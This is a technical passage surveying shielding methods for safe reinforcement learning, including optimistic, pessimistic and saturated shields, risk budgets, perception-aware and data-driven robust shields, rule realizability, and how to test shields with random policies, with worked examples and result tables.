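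The pessimistic shield assumes the worst on every other path. Let M(s) and M(s, a) be the largest possible probabilities of a violation, defined in the same way as m(s) and m(s, a) but with a maximum in place of the minimum. The shield adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst ones:

incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (M(sₖ) − M(sₖ, aₖ))

It allows a risky choice only if this total is at least M(s₀) − ν, the amount by which the most dangerous policy's risk exceeds the threshold.

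On the trip with three junctions, the optimistic shield has a slack of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Cutting at the first junction uses 0.09 of it. Cutting at the second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which is more than remains, so the shield makes the driver wait there. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. It makes the driver wait at the first junction, which adds 0.081, and then allows cutting at the second. Under either shield, a driver who always wants to cut does so exactly once, and the probability of a crash is 0.19.

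On the five-state model, the optimistic shield has a slack of 0.5. The agent reaches s₁ with probability 0.5, so a fatal action there uses exactly 0.5 and the shield allows it. By the same calculation, it allows the fatal action in s₂. The shield therefore leaves policy A unchanged, and A causes a violation with probability 1, twice the threshold. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both states and reduces the probability of a violation to 0, but it also overrides B and C.

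The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness and what Heck and colleagues call weak safety, meaning that at any moment, some policy that meets the threshold would have made the same choices along the path so far. Its violation probability can still be 1, which someone told only that the shield "guarantees safety" would probably not expect. The pessimistic shield has strong safety and weak permissiveness, meaning that it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to that point. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it was overly conservative and allowed much the same actions as the classical shield.

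### Saturated shields and the danger of updating them mid-run

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary in the five-state model. A shield could allow the fatal action in s₁ and block it in s₂, or do the reverse, and every policy would still stay within 0.5. It could also split the allowance, for example by letting the policy choose the fatal action with probability at most 0.3 in s₁ and at most 0.7 in s₂.

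Each of these shields is saturated, meaning that it has strong safety but would lose it by allowing even one more policy. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every model and threshold that some policy can meet. There are usually many, and none is the most permissive overall, since each allows policies that another blocks. Somebody therefore has to decide where the agent may take its allowed risk, a choice that classical shield theory does not require.

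No general algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, but Heck and colleagues approach one step by step. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices that an agent has proposed, each with the history that led up to it. For each entry, it tentatively allows the choice and computes the violation probability of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit. It keeps the choice if that probability is at most ν and discards it otherwise. The order of the entries matters, because allowing a choice of little use early on can leave too little room under ν for a more useful one later.

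In a simulated drone delivery with a threshold of 0.2, an agent trained only for reward had a violation probability of 0.240. The classical shield removed all risk but allowed only 20.7 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield built from a million logged steps allowed 65.6 per cent, with a violation probability of 0.200.

The same procedure can run during operation. After each episode, the program adds the choices it can safely add, and the new shield takes effect in the next episode. The shield stays fixed within each episode, so strong safety holds throughout. The drawback is that the shield blocks every new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it.

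Updating the shield at every step instead would let it allow a harmless choice at once, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can let unsafe policies through, even though every shield in the sequence is safe. Policy A is the counterexample. If chance takes the agent to s₁, the program allows the fatal action there because it has not used the allowance for s₂, and the agent enters the forbidden state. If chance takes the agent to s₂, the program allows the fatal action there for the corresponding reason, so the agent causes a violation in every run. The program uses the same allowance in both branches because it assigns the allowance only after chance has picked the branch.

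### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid using the same risk allowance twice by making the agent divide it up in advance. They extend each state s with a number q, the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. An episode starts in (s₀, p), where p is the threshold.

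In the state (s, q), the agent chooses an action a and also assigns a budget q(s′) to each possible next state. The shield accepts only combinations that satisfy two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q
q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The first condition requires that the average of the new budgets not exceed the current one. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, this condition applies to the mixture. In the second condition, β(s′) is an upper bound on m(s′), so the agent cannot set a budget below the lowest achievable risk. The usual method of computing m starts from zero and approaches the true values from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also gives upper bounds.

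A driver approaching the three junctions starts with a budget of 0.2. Cutting at the first junction leads to a crash with probability 0.1, and a crash has a budget of 1, so the budget q′ at the second junction must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2. This gives q′ ≤ 0.111. The shield rejects a second cut because it would leave at most 0.012 for the third junction, where the unavoidable risk is 0.1. A driver who waits at the first junction keeps the full 0.2 and can cut at the second.

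In the five-state model, the agent has to divide its budget in s₀, before chance takes it to s₁ or s₂. It can assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, which permits policy B, or 0 to s₁ and 1 to s₂, which permits policy C. No valid division permits policy A.

The first theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues states that the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p over an episode of any length. This holds because the expected budget never rises from one step to the next and so never exceeds p. The budget is 1 in an unsafe state and at least 0 elsewhere, so if the episode stops at the first unsafe state, the probability of having reached one cannot exceed the expected budget.

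The theorem covers every memoryless policy of the extended model, meaning every policy that chooses based only on s and q. These include a random choice among the accepted combinations and a neural network with its initial weights. Such a policy can still react to the past, because q summarizes how much risk the agent has already used. The short argument above also holds for policies with memory.

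Their second theorem shows that the shield still allows the best safe policy if β equals m exactly. In that case, a policy with the highest expected return in the extended model also has the highest expected return among all policies of the original model that meet the threshold. If β is only close to m, the best return under the shield comes close to that optimum, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. The theorem does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy available under the shield.

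These results are consistent with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the agent supplies information that an ordinary policy does not. Policies A and B both propose the fatal action in s₁, but under the budget scheme they must first specify how they divide the budget. A finished policy that outputs only actions cannot do this, so its owner would have to retrain it or add a rule for dividing the budget, and that rule would block some safe policies.

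The extended model also has more states and actions, which can slow learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless trained agents under the shield in several simulated tasks and report that the agents stayed within the threshold during and after training. One task was a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a threshold of 0.01.

### Reweighting whole manoeuvres

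Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, also look beyond single steps, but their method provides a different kind of assurance. It works with options, which are ready-made behaviours of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A set of logical rules gives the probability that a single action is safe. The safety of option o in state s is the expected product of these probabilities over all the steps of the option:

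P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … ]

The agent learns to estimate this number from experience, without a model of the environment. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Reweighting makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a policy chooses an option with safety 0.5 nine times out of ten and an option with safety 0.99 otherwise. After reweighting, it still chooses the more dangerous option 82 per cent of the time. If a policy always chooses the same option, the rescaling cancels the reweighting, so the shield changes nothing unless that option's estimated safety is exactly zero.

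The method therefore does not guarantee a maximum risk per step or per episode. Ascari and colleagues prove only that the safety of an option is well defined and that repeated calculation reaches it, provided the option has a maximum length. Even a correct estimate covers only one option, and risk accumulates over successive options just as it does over single steps. An agent that carries out 50 options, each with a safety of 0.99, has a 39 per cent chance of at least one violation.

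The evidence for the method comes from experiments on a small simulated city map where the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous move. Compared with a shield that reweights single actions, the method reduced violations by 98 per cent when the agent had learned the safety estimates beforehand, and by 75 per cent when it learned them during training. These are averages over ten training runs with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. They measure how often particular agents failed, and another policy under the same shield could fail far more often.

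### What each shield guarantees

All the guarantees in the table assume a correct model and a threshold that some policy can meet.

| Shield | What the proof guarantees | Does it hold for every policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield, started in the safe region | The system never reaches a forbidden state. | Yes |
| Limit of ε on the risk of each step | The probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. | Yes, but the bound approaches 1 as n grows |
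| δ-shield | The safest policy remains available. | No bound on the violation probability of an arbitrary policy |
| Optimistic shield | At every moment, some policy within the threshold would have made the same choices along the path so far. | Yes, but the violation probability can exceed ν |
| Pessimistic shield | The probability of a violation over the whole episode is at most ν. | Yes |
| Saturated shield | The probability of a violation over the whole episode is at most ν, and the shield could not allow any further policy without losing this bound. | Yes |
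| Shield built from logged choices, updated between episodes | The probability of a violation in each episode is at most ν. | Yes |
| The same shield, updated at every step | None | No; some policies exceed ν |
| Risk budget in the state | The probability of a violation over the whole episode is at most p. | Yes, for every memoryless policy that chooses both actions and budgets |
| Probabilistic option shielding | The safety value of each option is well defined. | No bound per step or per episode |

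## Checking what the guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees are about a model, and they carry over to a real machine only if the machine meets the conditions that the proofs use. The proof for the classical shield assumes that the system starts in the safe region W, that the shield can look up the current state and find an allowed action there, and that the model lists every state that could follow. These conditions hold by definition in the model, but any of them can fail on a real machine, which can also do harm that nobody wrote into the specification.

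| Condition | How it fails | How the failure shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model covers everything the environment can do. | A next state occurs that is missing from Post(s, a). | The system leaves W after an allowed action. | Log every transition and check it against Post(s, a). |
| The episode starts in the safe region. | An operator switches the machine on in a bad position. | The shield has no action to offer, or a violation soon follows. | Look up the start state in W before each episode. |
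| The shield receives the true state. | A sensor or image classifier confuses two states. | The system leaves W after an action that was allowed in the reported state. | Compare reports with the true state, separately for each state. |
| The dynamics stay the same. | Brakes wear or a road freezes. | Recent transitions differ from those behind the model. | Repeat the original measurements at fixed intervals. |
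| A safe action always exists. | Two rules contradict each other in some state. | The shield returns no action and the run gets stuck. | Prove it for every state before deployment. |
| The shield answers in time. | A computation outlasts the control cycle. | Commands arrive late or not at all. | Measure the slowest response on the final hardware. |
| The specification names the harm that matters. | The designer overlooks a kind of harm. | People report damage, but the log contains no violation. | Compare incident reports with the log. |

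Model errors and sensor errors look alike in a log, because in both cases the system leaves W after the shield allows an action. An engineer can tell them apart with an independent record of the true state, such as one from ceiling cameras in a test hall. If the shield would have blocked the action in the true state, the error was in the sensors. If it would have allowed the action there too, the model left out something that could happen.

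A gap in the specification is harder to find. The car's specification covers only the wall. If the vehicle were a bus and the shield braked so hard that standing passengers fell over, the guarantee would still hold. Testing the shield against its specification can't reveal this gap, so someone who knows how people will use the machine has to review the specification.

### When the sensors misread the state

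Suppose the car is at d = 2 with v = 2, but a sensor reports d = 3. The shield allows coasting because it would be safe at d = 3, but after coasting from d = 2, the car hits the wall whatever it does next.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, adapt an ordinary shield to agents whose perception component, usually a neural network, sometimes reports the wrong state. They treat the transition probabilities as exact. Testing the component on labelled examples beforehand gives an interval for Z(o | s), the probability that the component reports o when the true state is s, for each s and o. An MDP in which the agent receives only such reports is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the intervals make it an interval POMDP.

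The shield cannot look up the state, so it works with a belief b, which assigns each state s a probability b(s) given all the actions and reports so far. For each action a, it computes

φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s in which the ordinary shield allows a

φₐ(b) is the probability, under the belief b, that a is an allowed action. Many beliefs fit the same history because the error rates are known only as intervals. The shield allows a only if φₐ(b) is at least a threshold β for all of these beliefs.

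In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example there are two states, and the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The component now reports o, which has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.538

and the highest is 0.871. If action a is safe only in state 1, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would arrive at a belief of 0.727 and allow it.

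Over many steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield encloses it in a larger set with a simpler shape, called an envelope. The envelope can make the shield block more actions than necessary, but never allow one that the exact set would rule out.

Let γ be a lower bound on the probability that an allowed action keeps the system in the safe set. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with confidence λ in the test data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. As before, small risks add up, so with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the bound is only 0.358.

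The theorem also assumes that the agent always has an allowed action, but under uncertainty it may have none. For example, a robot might be at either end of a corridor, where only "left" is safe at one end and only "right" at the other. If both ends are about equally likely, neither action reaches the threshold, so neither is allowed. The safety game guarantees an allowed action when the state is known and in W, but not when the agent knows only a set of possible states.

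Scarbro and Mangal therefore sort rollouts into three outcomes. A rollout fails if it reaches a forbidden state, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, and counts as safe if neither happens before the time limit. They ran 200 rollouts per condition with a trained controller. In the TaxiNet task, an aircraft follows a runway's centre line by camera, and the model has 16 states and 16 possible reports. In the Obstacle task, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but only three possible reports.

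The table compares the envelope shield with three simpler ones. The first uses only the latest report, and the second keeps a single belief based on point estimates of the error rates. The third, from Carr and colleagues, records which states are still possible but not how likely they are. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

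| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Latest report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Possible states | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Latest report | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Possible states | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

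Counting only failures would favor the two shields that never completed a run. A stuck run may not be harmless, though. The simulation ends when the shield has no command to issue, but a real aircraft would keep rolling.

The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield in both tasks, but more of its runs got stuck. It still failed in a quarter of the TaxiNet runs, which Scarbro and Mangal attribute mainly to the camera, since a shield cannot recover information that the sensor never supplied. These figures are also slightly optimistic because the best threshold was chosen after the results were known. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, the envelope shield failed in 34 per cent of the TaxiNet runs. In a third task, balancing a pole, each report almost identifies the state. The envelope shield was too slow to run on this task, but the simpler shields failed in at most 3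 per cent of runs and never got stuck.

The intervals describe the errors in each state separately, so they stay valid when a new policy visits some states more often than the old one did. This matters for a guarantee about arbitrary policies. Conformal prediction, a common alternative, outputs a set of states that contains the true one in a stated share of cases, but that share depends on the mix of cases, which a new policy can change. Neither method covers every change in the error rates themselves, so intervals measured in sunshine may not hold in fog.

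### When nobody knows the transition probabilities

The probabilistic shields described earlier need exact transition probabilities, but a designer usually has only data. The obvious estimate, the observed frequency, can be misleading. On the slippery track, where each move has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way, there is a 6 per cent chance that at most five of 100 trial moves slip. A shield built on a slip rate of 0.05 would put the smallest achievable risk of falling at 0.053 and accept a threshold of 0.06, although the smallest achievable risk is actually 0.11.

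*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. The interval is calculated from the number of trials and outcomes by the Clopper–Pearson method. At 95 per cent confidence, 10 slips in 100 moves give an interval from 0.049 to 0.176, and 100 slips in 1,000 moves give one from 0.082 to 0.120.

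The shield then treats the environment as an opponent who may pick any probabilities P within the intervals. It builds on the risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, in which the agent assigns a budget q(s′) to each possible next state. The average of the new budgets must now stay within the current budget q even for the worst choice of P:

max over P of Σ P(s′) q(s′) ≤ q

On the track, with 1,000 moves, the worst slip rate is 0.120 and the safest policy's risk is 0.137, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so a shield exists. With 100 moves, the worst-case risk is 0.21, so the designer cannot build a shield for 0.15, even though that threshold is achievable in reality.

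The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. With a confidence of, say, 95 per cent, all the true probabilities lie in their intervals. If they do, every policy that follows the shield's rules keeps the probability of a violation at or below p. The threshold p limits the risk within an episode, whereas the confidence level reflects chance in the data collection, which happens once. If the data were misleading, the probability of a violation may exceed p in every episode, and running more episodes does not average the error out.

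Data also cannot show that an event is impossible. After a thousand moves without a slip, the interval for the slip probability still runs from 0 to 0.0037. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. With p_min = 0.01, about 370 trials of one action in one state, all with the same outcome, are enough to exclude any other outcome at 95 per cent confidence. Reaching the same confidence about all 253,125 conceivable transitions together in a 15 by 15 grid with five actions takes about 1,600 trials of each action in each state. Events rarer than p_min can still go undetected, which matters because accidents often begin with rare events.

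Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on six simulated tasks, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met their safety thresholds whenever there was enough data to build them. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the threshold with small and moderate samples, even where they earned high rewards. As the data grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the exact model. But each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy with a violation probability of 0.05 per episode has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. These tests can therefore expose a bad shield, but only the proof can confirm that a shield meets a strict threshold.

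The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect the data while the agent learns. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, their program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. This shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest.

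A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data about. The agent then never tries them, so the program never gets the data that might show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and pick any action at random, which leaves those steps unprotected.

For the remaining steps, the assurance depends on the estimator. Brorholt and colleagues tested three, one of which produces intervals with a stated confidence from a finite amount of data. Their default estimator needs less data, but its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values only as the number of visits grows without limit. Even correct intervals would not bound the risk of a whole episode, because the shield does not track the risk the agent has already taken.

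The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with each training run repeated 100 times. In most tasks, the agent caused about as many violations during training as under a shield computed from the true probabilities. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, however, the final policies had an 8.3 per cent chance of an unsafe episode, above the shield's limit of 5 per cent. The other aircraft moves at random, so the estimates improved slowly, and the shield mostly used its rule for cases where no action qualifies.

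The length of the lookahead also mattered. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies had a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the policies took the safe road and the chance fell to zero.

Both methods assume that the probabilities never change. If a machine's brakes wear, years of old data produce a narrow interval around a value that no longer applies. A designer who expects such changes has to either discard old data, which widens the intervals again, or compare recent data with the model and stop the machine when the two don't match.

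### When the rules leave no safe action

The algorithm for the safety game removes every state that has no allowed action, so the finished shield always has something to offer. For continuous states and actions, engineers often write the shield as a set of rules instead, and the rules can conflict. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore check the rules for realizability before the robot runs. A set of rules is realizable if

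for every observation o and every memory h of the shield, some action a satisfies all the rules

Satisfiability is a weaker property. It requires only one combination of o, h and a that satisfies the rules, so rules that work only in an empty room would be satisfiable.

Kim and colleagues tested a simulated robot that drives among unknown obstacles, using a laser scanner that measures distances in 23 directions. One set of rules limits how far the robot may turn and drive at each step to prevent collisions. With these rules alone, runs that would have ended in a collision often ended in a timeout instead, because the robot kept moving back and forth. To prevent such loops, Kim and colleagues added a rule that forbids the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. Exact repetition is rare in a continuous space, so the program divides positions and actions into cells and compares the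 cells.

The rule against loops can leave the robot with no allowed action. Suppose obstacles leave it four distinguishable actions, none of which takes it out of its current cell. If the shield remembers four or more steps, the robot can try all four, after which the rules forbid every action. The table shows the number of test episodes, out of 500, in which the shield found no safe action.

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
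|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered steps and 30 action cells, the shield found a safe action every time, but the formal check showed that some states have no safe action. The episodes covered only the states that one agent visited, and another policy could reach the others. The check can also be too strict because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it includes states that the shielded robot may never reach.

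A program that checks realizability may run forever on rules that combine continuous values with memory. This can happen when a rule refers to a variable's previous value, which may depend on the one before it, and so on without limit. Kim and colleagues avoid such references where the current state and action fully determine the relevant next values. The rule states which region the proposed action will take the robot to, rather than recording where the robot was. The check then always finishes, but the variables in the rule must have deterministic dynamics.

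Passing the check does not ensure that the other conditions hold. One agent in the tests drove without its distance readings and collided in 78 per cent of runs. With the complete shield, it still collided in about 1 per cent of runs, because the scanner measures in a limited number of directions and can miss an obstacle. The collision rules also cover just the next step, which is enough only because the simulated robot has no momentum.

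A shield must also find a safe action before the controller has to act. In Kim and colleagues' program, an optimizer searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the optimizer exceeds its time limit, a solver supplies any safe action, but the solver also takes time, and they list real-time operation as an open problem. In the TaxiNet task, Scarbro and Mangal's envelope shield took 83.1 milliseconds per decision on average, against 9.4 microseconds for the single-belief shield. That average would fit within the 100 milliseconds available to a controller that acts ten times a second, but a designer would still need to know the slowest case.

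### How much assurance each kind of shield gives

If a shield's model is correct or conservative, its guarantee is certain within that model. When data replace part of the model, the guarantee holds only at some confidence level, and only under conditions like those in which the data were collected.

Intervals from counts work for a finite number of states. For continuous dynamics, some methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value with a margin of error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that safety guarantees from one such method depend on the prior, which is what the designer assumes about the dynamics before seeing data. They also depend on a known Lyapunov function, which is used to prove stability and is hard to construct in practice. The stated probability is therefore reliable only if those assumptions hold, and more data from the same machine may not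 reveal that they are wrong.

Goodall (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, considers classical shielding too restrictive for many continuous tasks and uses approximate model-based shielding instead. Brorholt and colleagues describe an earlier version of this method as estimating safety by simulating possible futures in a learned model. Goodall claims strong probabilistic guarantees for the continuous version, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that shields on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite number of samples. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how accurate the learned model must be for the guarantee to hold, and whether anyone has shown that it is that accurate.

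| Basis of the shield | What its designer can claim | What the claim needs besides the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or conservative model | No violation, or a violation probability of at most p | A correct model |
| Transition intervals from samples | With the stated confidence, a violation probability of at most p | Unchanged dynamics, and known possible transitions or a known p_min |
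| Perception intervals from labelled data | With confidence λ, safety for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ | Exact dynamics and unchanged error rates |
| Gaussian process | A high-probability bound | A suitable prior and, in some methods, a known Lyapunov function |
| Estimates without a finite-sample bound | Convergence to the true probabilities with unlimited data | Repeated visits to every relevant transition |
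| Learned filter without a formal bound | The violation rate observed in tests | Test conditions and policies like those in use |

A neural network that approximates the safety value, like the one Oh and colleagues tested, belongs in the last row. A policy that steers towards states where the network's estimate is wrong could cause far more violations than occurred in the tests.

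## Running a random or untrained policy under the shield

The natural first test of a finished shield is to run it with an untrained policy, such as one that chooses uniformly at random among all actions. Such a policy soon proposes forbidden actions for the shield to block. Since the policy is untrained, safe rollouts cannot be the result of learning.

A trained policy is less useful for testing a shield because it may avoid danger by itself. In the larger of two drone delivery models that Heck and colleagues use, a "timid" agent, trained to prefer safe choices, reaches a bad state with probability 0.016 without any shield. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random is certain to reach one eventually. If a wiring mistake left the shield disconnected, the timid agent would still have a 45 per cent chance of completing 50 rollouts without a violation, and the tester might credit the shield.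 The random agent would probably expose the mistake within the first few rollouts.

A shield also has to handle random behaviour in practice because, as Jansen and colleagues point out, a learning agent chooses random actions while it explores its surroundings.

### Setting up the test

The proof covers every start state in the safe region W, so the test should use many of them. If the car from the earlier example starts at rest with 20 free cells, no driver can propose a forbidden action before the sixth step. If it starts at speed 4 with six free cells, the shield allows only braking, and a random driver has a two-in-three chance of proposing a forbidden action at the first step. Starting from states like this one, on the boundary of W, tests the shield immediately. A few rollouts should also start outside W, to check that the shield reports the problem instead of letting every proposal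 through.

The car's model is small enough for a program to check all 285 combinations of a safe state and an action, which is more thorough than any number of rollouts. Rollouts are still worth running because they also test the connections between the shield, the policy and the controller.

Each rollout must be long enough to give the policy time to reach a bad state. In the smaller drone model of Heck and colleagues, the random agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.962 without a shield. When they simulated this agent under the optimistic shield in episodes of 50 steps, it reached a bad state in only about 27 per cent of them. The shield allowed all of the agent's actions, so the time limit probably explains the difference. Rollouts that reach the time limit should therefore be counted separately from both violations and successes.

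Rarer faults take more rollouts to find. Suppose a programming error makes the shield on the track block "left" in cell 2 instead of cell 1. A random walker starting in cell 1 then falls at its first step half the time, so the chance of seeing no fall in ten rollouts is about one in a thousand. A fault that causes a violation in one rollout out of 1,000 takes about 3,000 rollouts to find with 95 per cent probability.

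A random policy varies only the agent's actions. The environment may also produce rare outcomes that the shield must withstand, and a simulator can force them. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) built a simulation with an "unlucky" switch that gives every action its worst possible outcome.

The tester should also run the same policy without the shield, in a simulator, from the same start states. If the policy rarely causes a violation there, counting violations under the shield will hardly distinguish a working shield from a broken one. In one task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), for example, the shield often did not restrict the agent at all, and the actions it did block would have led to a collision only with a very low probability.

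For each step, the tester should log the state the shield received, the true state if available, the proposed action, the allowed actions, the executed action, the next state, the reward and the shield's response time. For each rollout, the tester should log the start state, random seed, outcome, return and number of interventions. The seed lets the tester replay a failure exactly.

### What a single violation means

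If a shield is supposed to rule out every violation, one violation proves that something is wrong. The place to look for the fault is the first step at which the system was outside W, which may be several steps before the violation.

| What the log shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The system was outside W at the start. | The start state |
| The controller executed an action other than the one the shield returned. | The connection between shield and controller |
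| The shield received a state other than the true one. | The sensors, or the code that passes on their reports |
| The shield allowed an action that can lead out of W in its own model. | The shield's code or its stored table |
| The next state is missing from Post(s, a). | The model |

The case in the last row cannot occur if the rollouts use the same model the shield was computed from. Testing in that model first, then in an independent simulator, and only then on the machine therefore saves time. If the shield tolerates some risk, a single violation does not prove that anything is wrong.

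*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case of a faulty model. Its program learns the shield's model from the agent's own rollouts, and during training it treats actions with unknown effects as harmless. The shield therefore allows everything at the start, when the program has no data. In one group of simulated grids, with pits close to slippery tiles, the agents consistently fell into pits early in training, and their average return was about −100, the penalty for a fall. The shield worked correctly for its model, but the model contained no pits. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that an action with unknown effects causes a violation.

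### A random walk on the track

The six-cell track is small enough for exact results. A random walker starts in cell 1 and chooses left or right with equal probability at each step.

Let pₖ be the probability that the unshielded walker, starting in cell k, reaches the goal before falling off the cliff. Then p₀ = 0, p₅ = 1, and every other pₖ is the average of the values in the two neighbouring cells, so pₖ rises in equal steps of 0.2. From cell 1, the walker therefore reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.8.

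With the shield, "left" in cell 1 becomes "right" and the walker never falls. Let dₖ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. In cell 1 the shield leaves only one move, so d₁ = 1. In cells 2, 3 and 4, the walker moves right half the time. Otherwise it moves left and has to get back to cell k before it can try again:

dₖ = 1 + ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = dₖ₋₁ + 2

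The four stages take 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps on average, 16 in total. The best policy, "always go right", needs 4. The walker can reach the goal only after an even number of steps. It arrives after exactly 4 steps with probability 8/64, after 6 with probability 8/64 and after 8 with probability 7/64. Its probability of arriving within 8 steps is therefore 23/64, or 36 per cent.

Now suppose that when the agent proposes "left" in cell 1, the shield substitutes "stay", an action the agent cannot choose itself. The agent then stays in cell 1 until the coin comes up "right", which takes two steps on average, so d₁ = 2. The four stages take an average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, or 20 in total.

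| Policy | What the shield does with "left" in cell 1 | Falls | Average steps per episode | Reaches the goal within 8 steps | Average interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No shield | 80% | 4 | 14% | – |
| Random | Replaces it with "right" | 0% | 16 | 36% | 2 |
| Random | Replaces it with "stay" | 0% | 20 | 25% | 4 |
| Always right | Never has to act | 0% | 4 | 100% | 0 |

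Both fallback actions keep the walker safe, but "stay" makes it 25 per cent slower because the shield has it stand still four times on average, and each time adds a step.

With either fallback, the shield intervenes in 80 per cent of rollouts, the ones in which the same coin tosses would have sent an unshielded walker over the cliff. The other 20 per cent reach the goal without intervention and so don't test the shield, which is why the log has to record interventions as well as violations.

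Average episode length can mislead when reported without outcomes. Unshielded random walks last 4 steps on average, the same as the best policy's episodes, because most of them end early at the cliff. Return can also mislead. With a discount factor of 1 and no time limit, the shielded random walker has an expected return of 1, the same as the best policy, because it always reaches the goal eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 0.34, compared with 0.73 for the best policy.

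### Random agents in four larger models

Heck and colleagues tested shields with three agents: a greedy one trained only for reward, the timid one, and one that chooses uniformly at random among the available actions. They used four models. The first is a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with a pit and some slippery cells. The second is a power-management task in which the agent should serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells.

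The table shows the results for the random agent. The additive δ-shield limits how far an action's risk may exceed that of the safest action, and Heck and colleagues ran it at three safety thresholds per model.

| Model | Violation probability without a shield | With the classical shield | Share of actions the classical shield allowed | With the additive δ-shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.733 | 0 | 11.6% | 0 at thresholds 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
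| Power management | 0.131 | 0 | 79.8% | 0.131 at thresholds 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Small drone grid | 0.962 | 0 | 72.2% | 0.052 at thresholds 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Large drone grid | 1 | 0 | 76.2% | 0.016 at threshold 0.01, and 0.101 at 0.05 and 0.2 |

The classical shield reduced the random agent's risk to zero in every model. Heck and colleagues calculated these probabilities with a model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a model. The results therefore depend on the model, which was also used to construct the shield, but not on the number of simulated rollouts. The share of allowed actions covers the first 50 steps.

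The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in three of the four models, at both 0.01 and 0.05. In the power-management task, it allowed every action of the random agent, so the agent's risk was unchanged.

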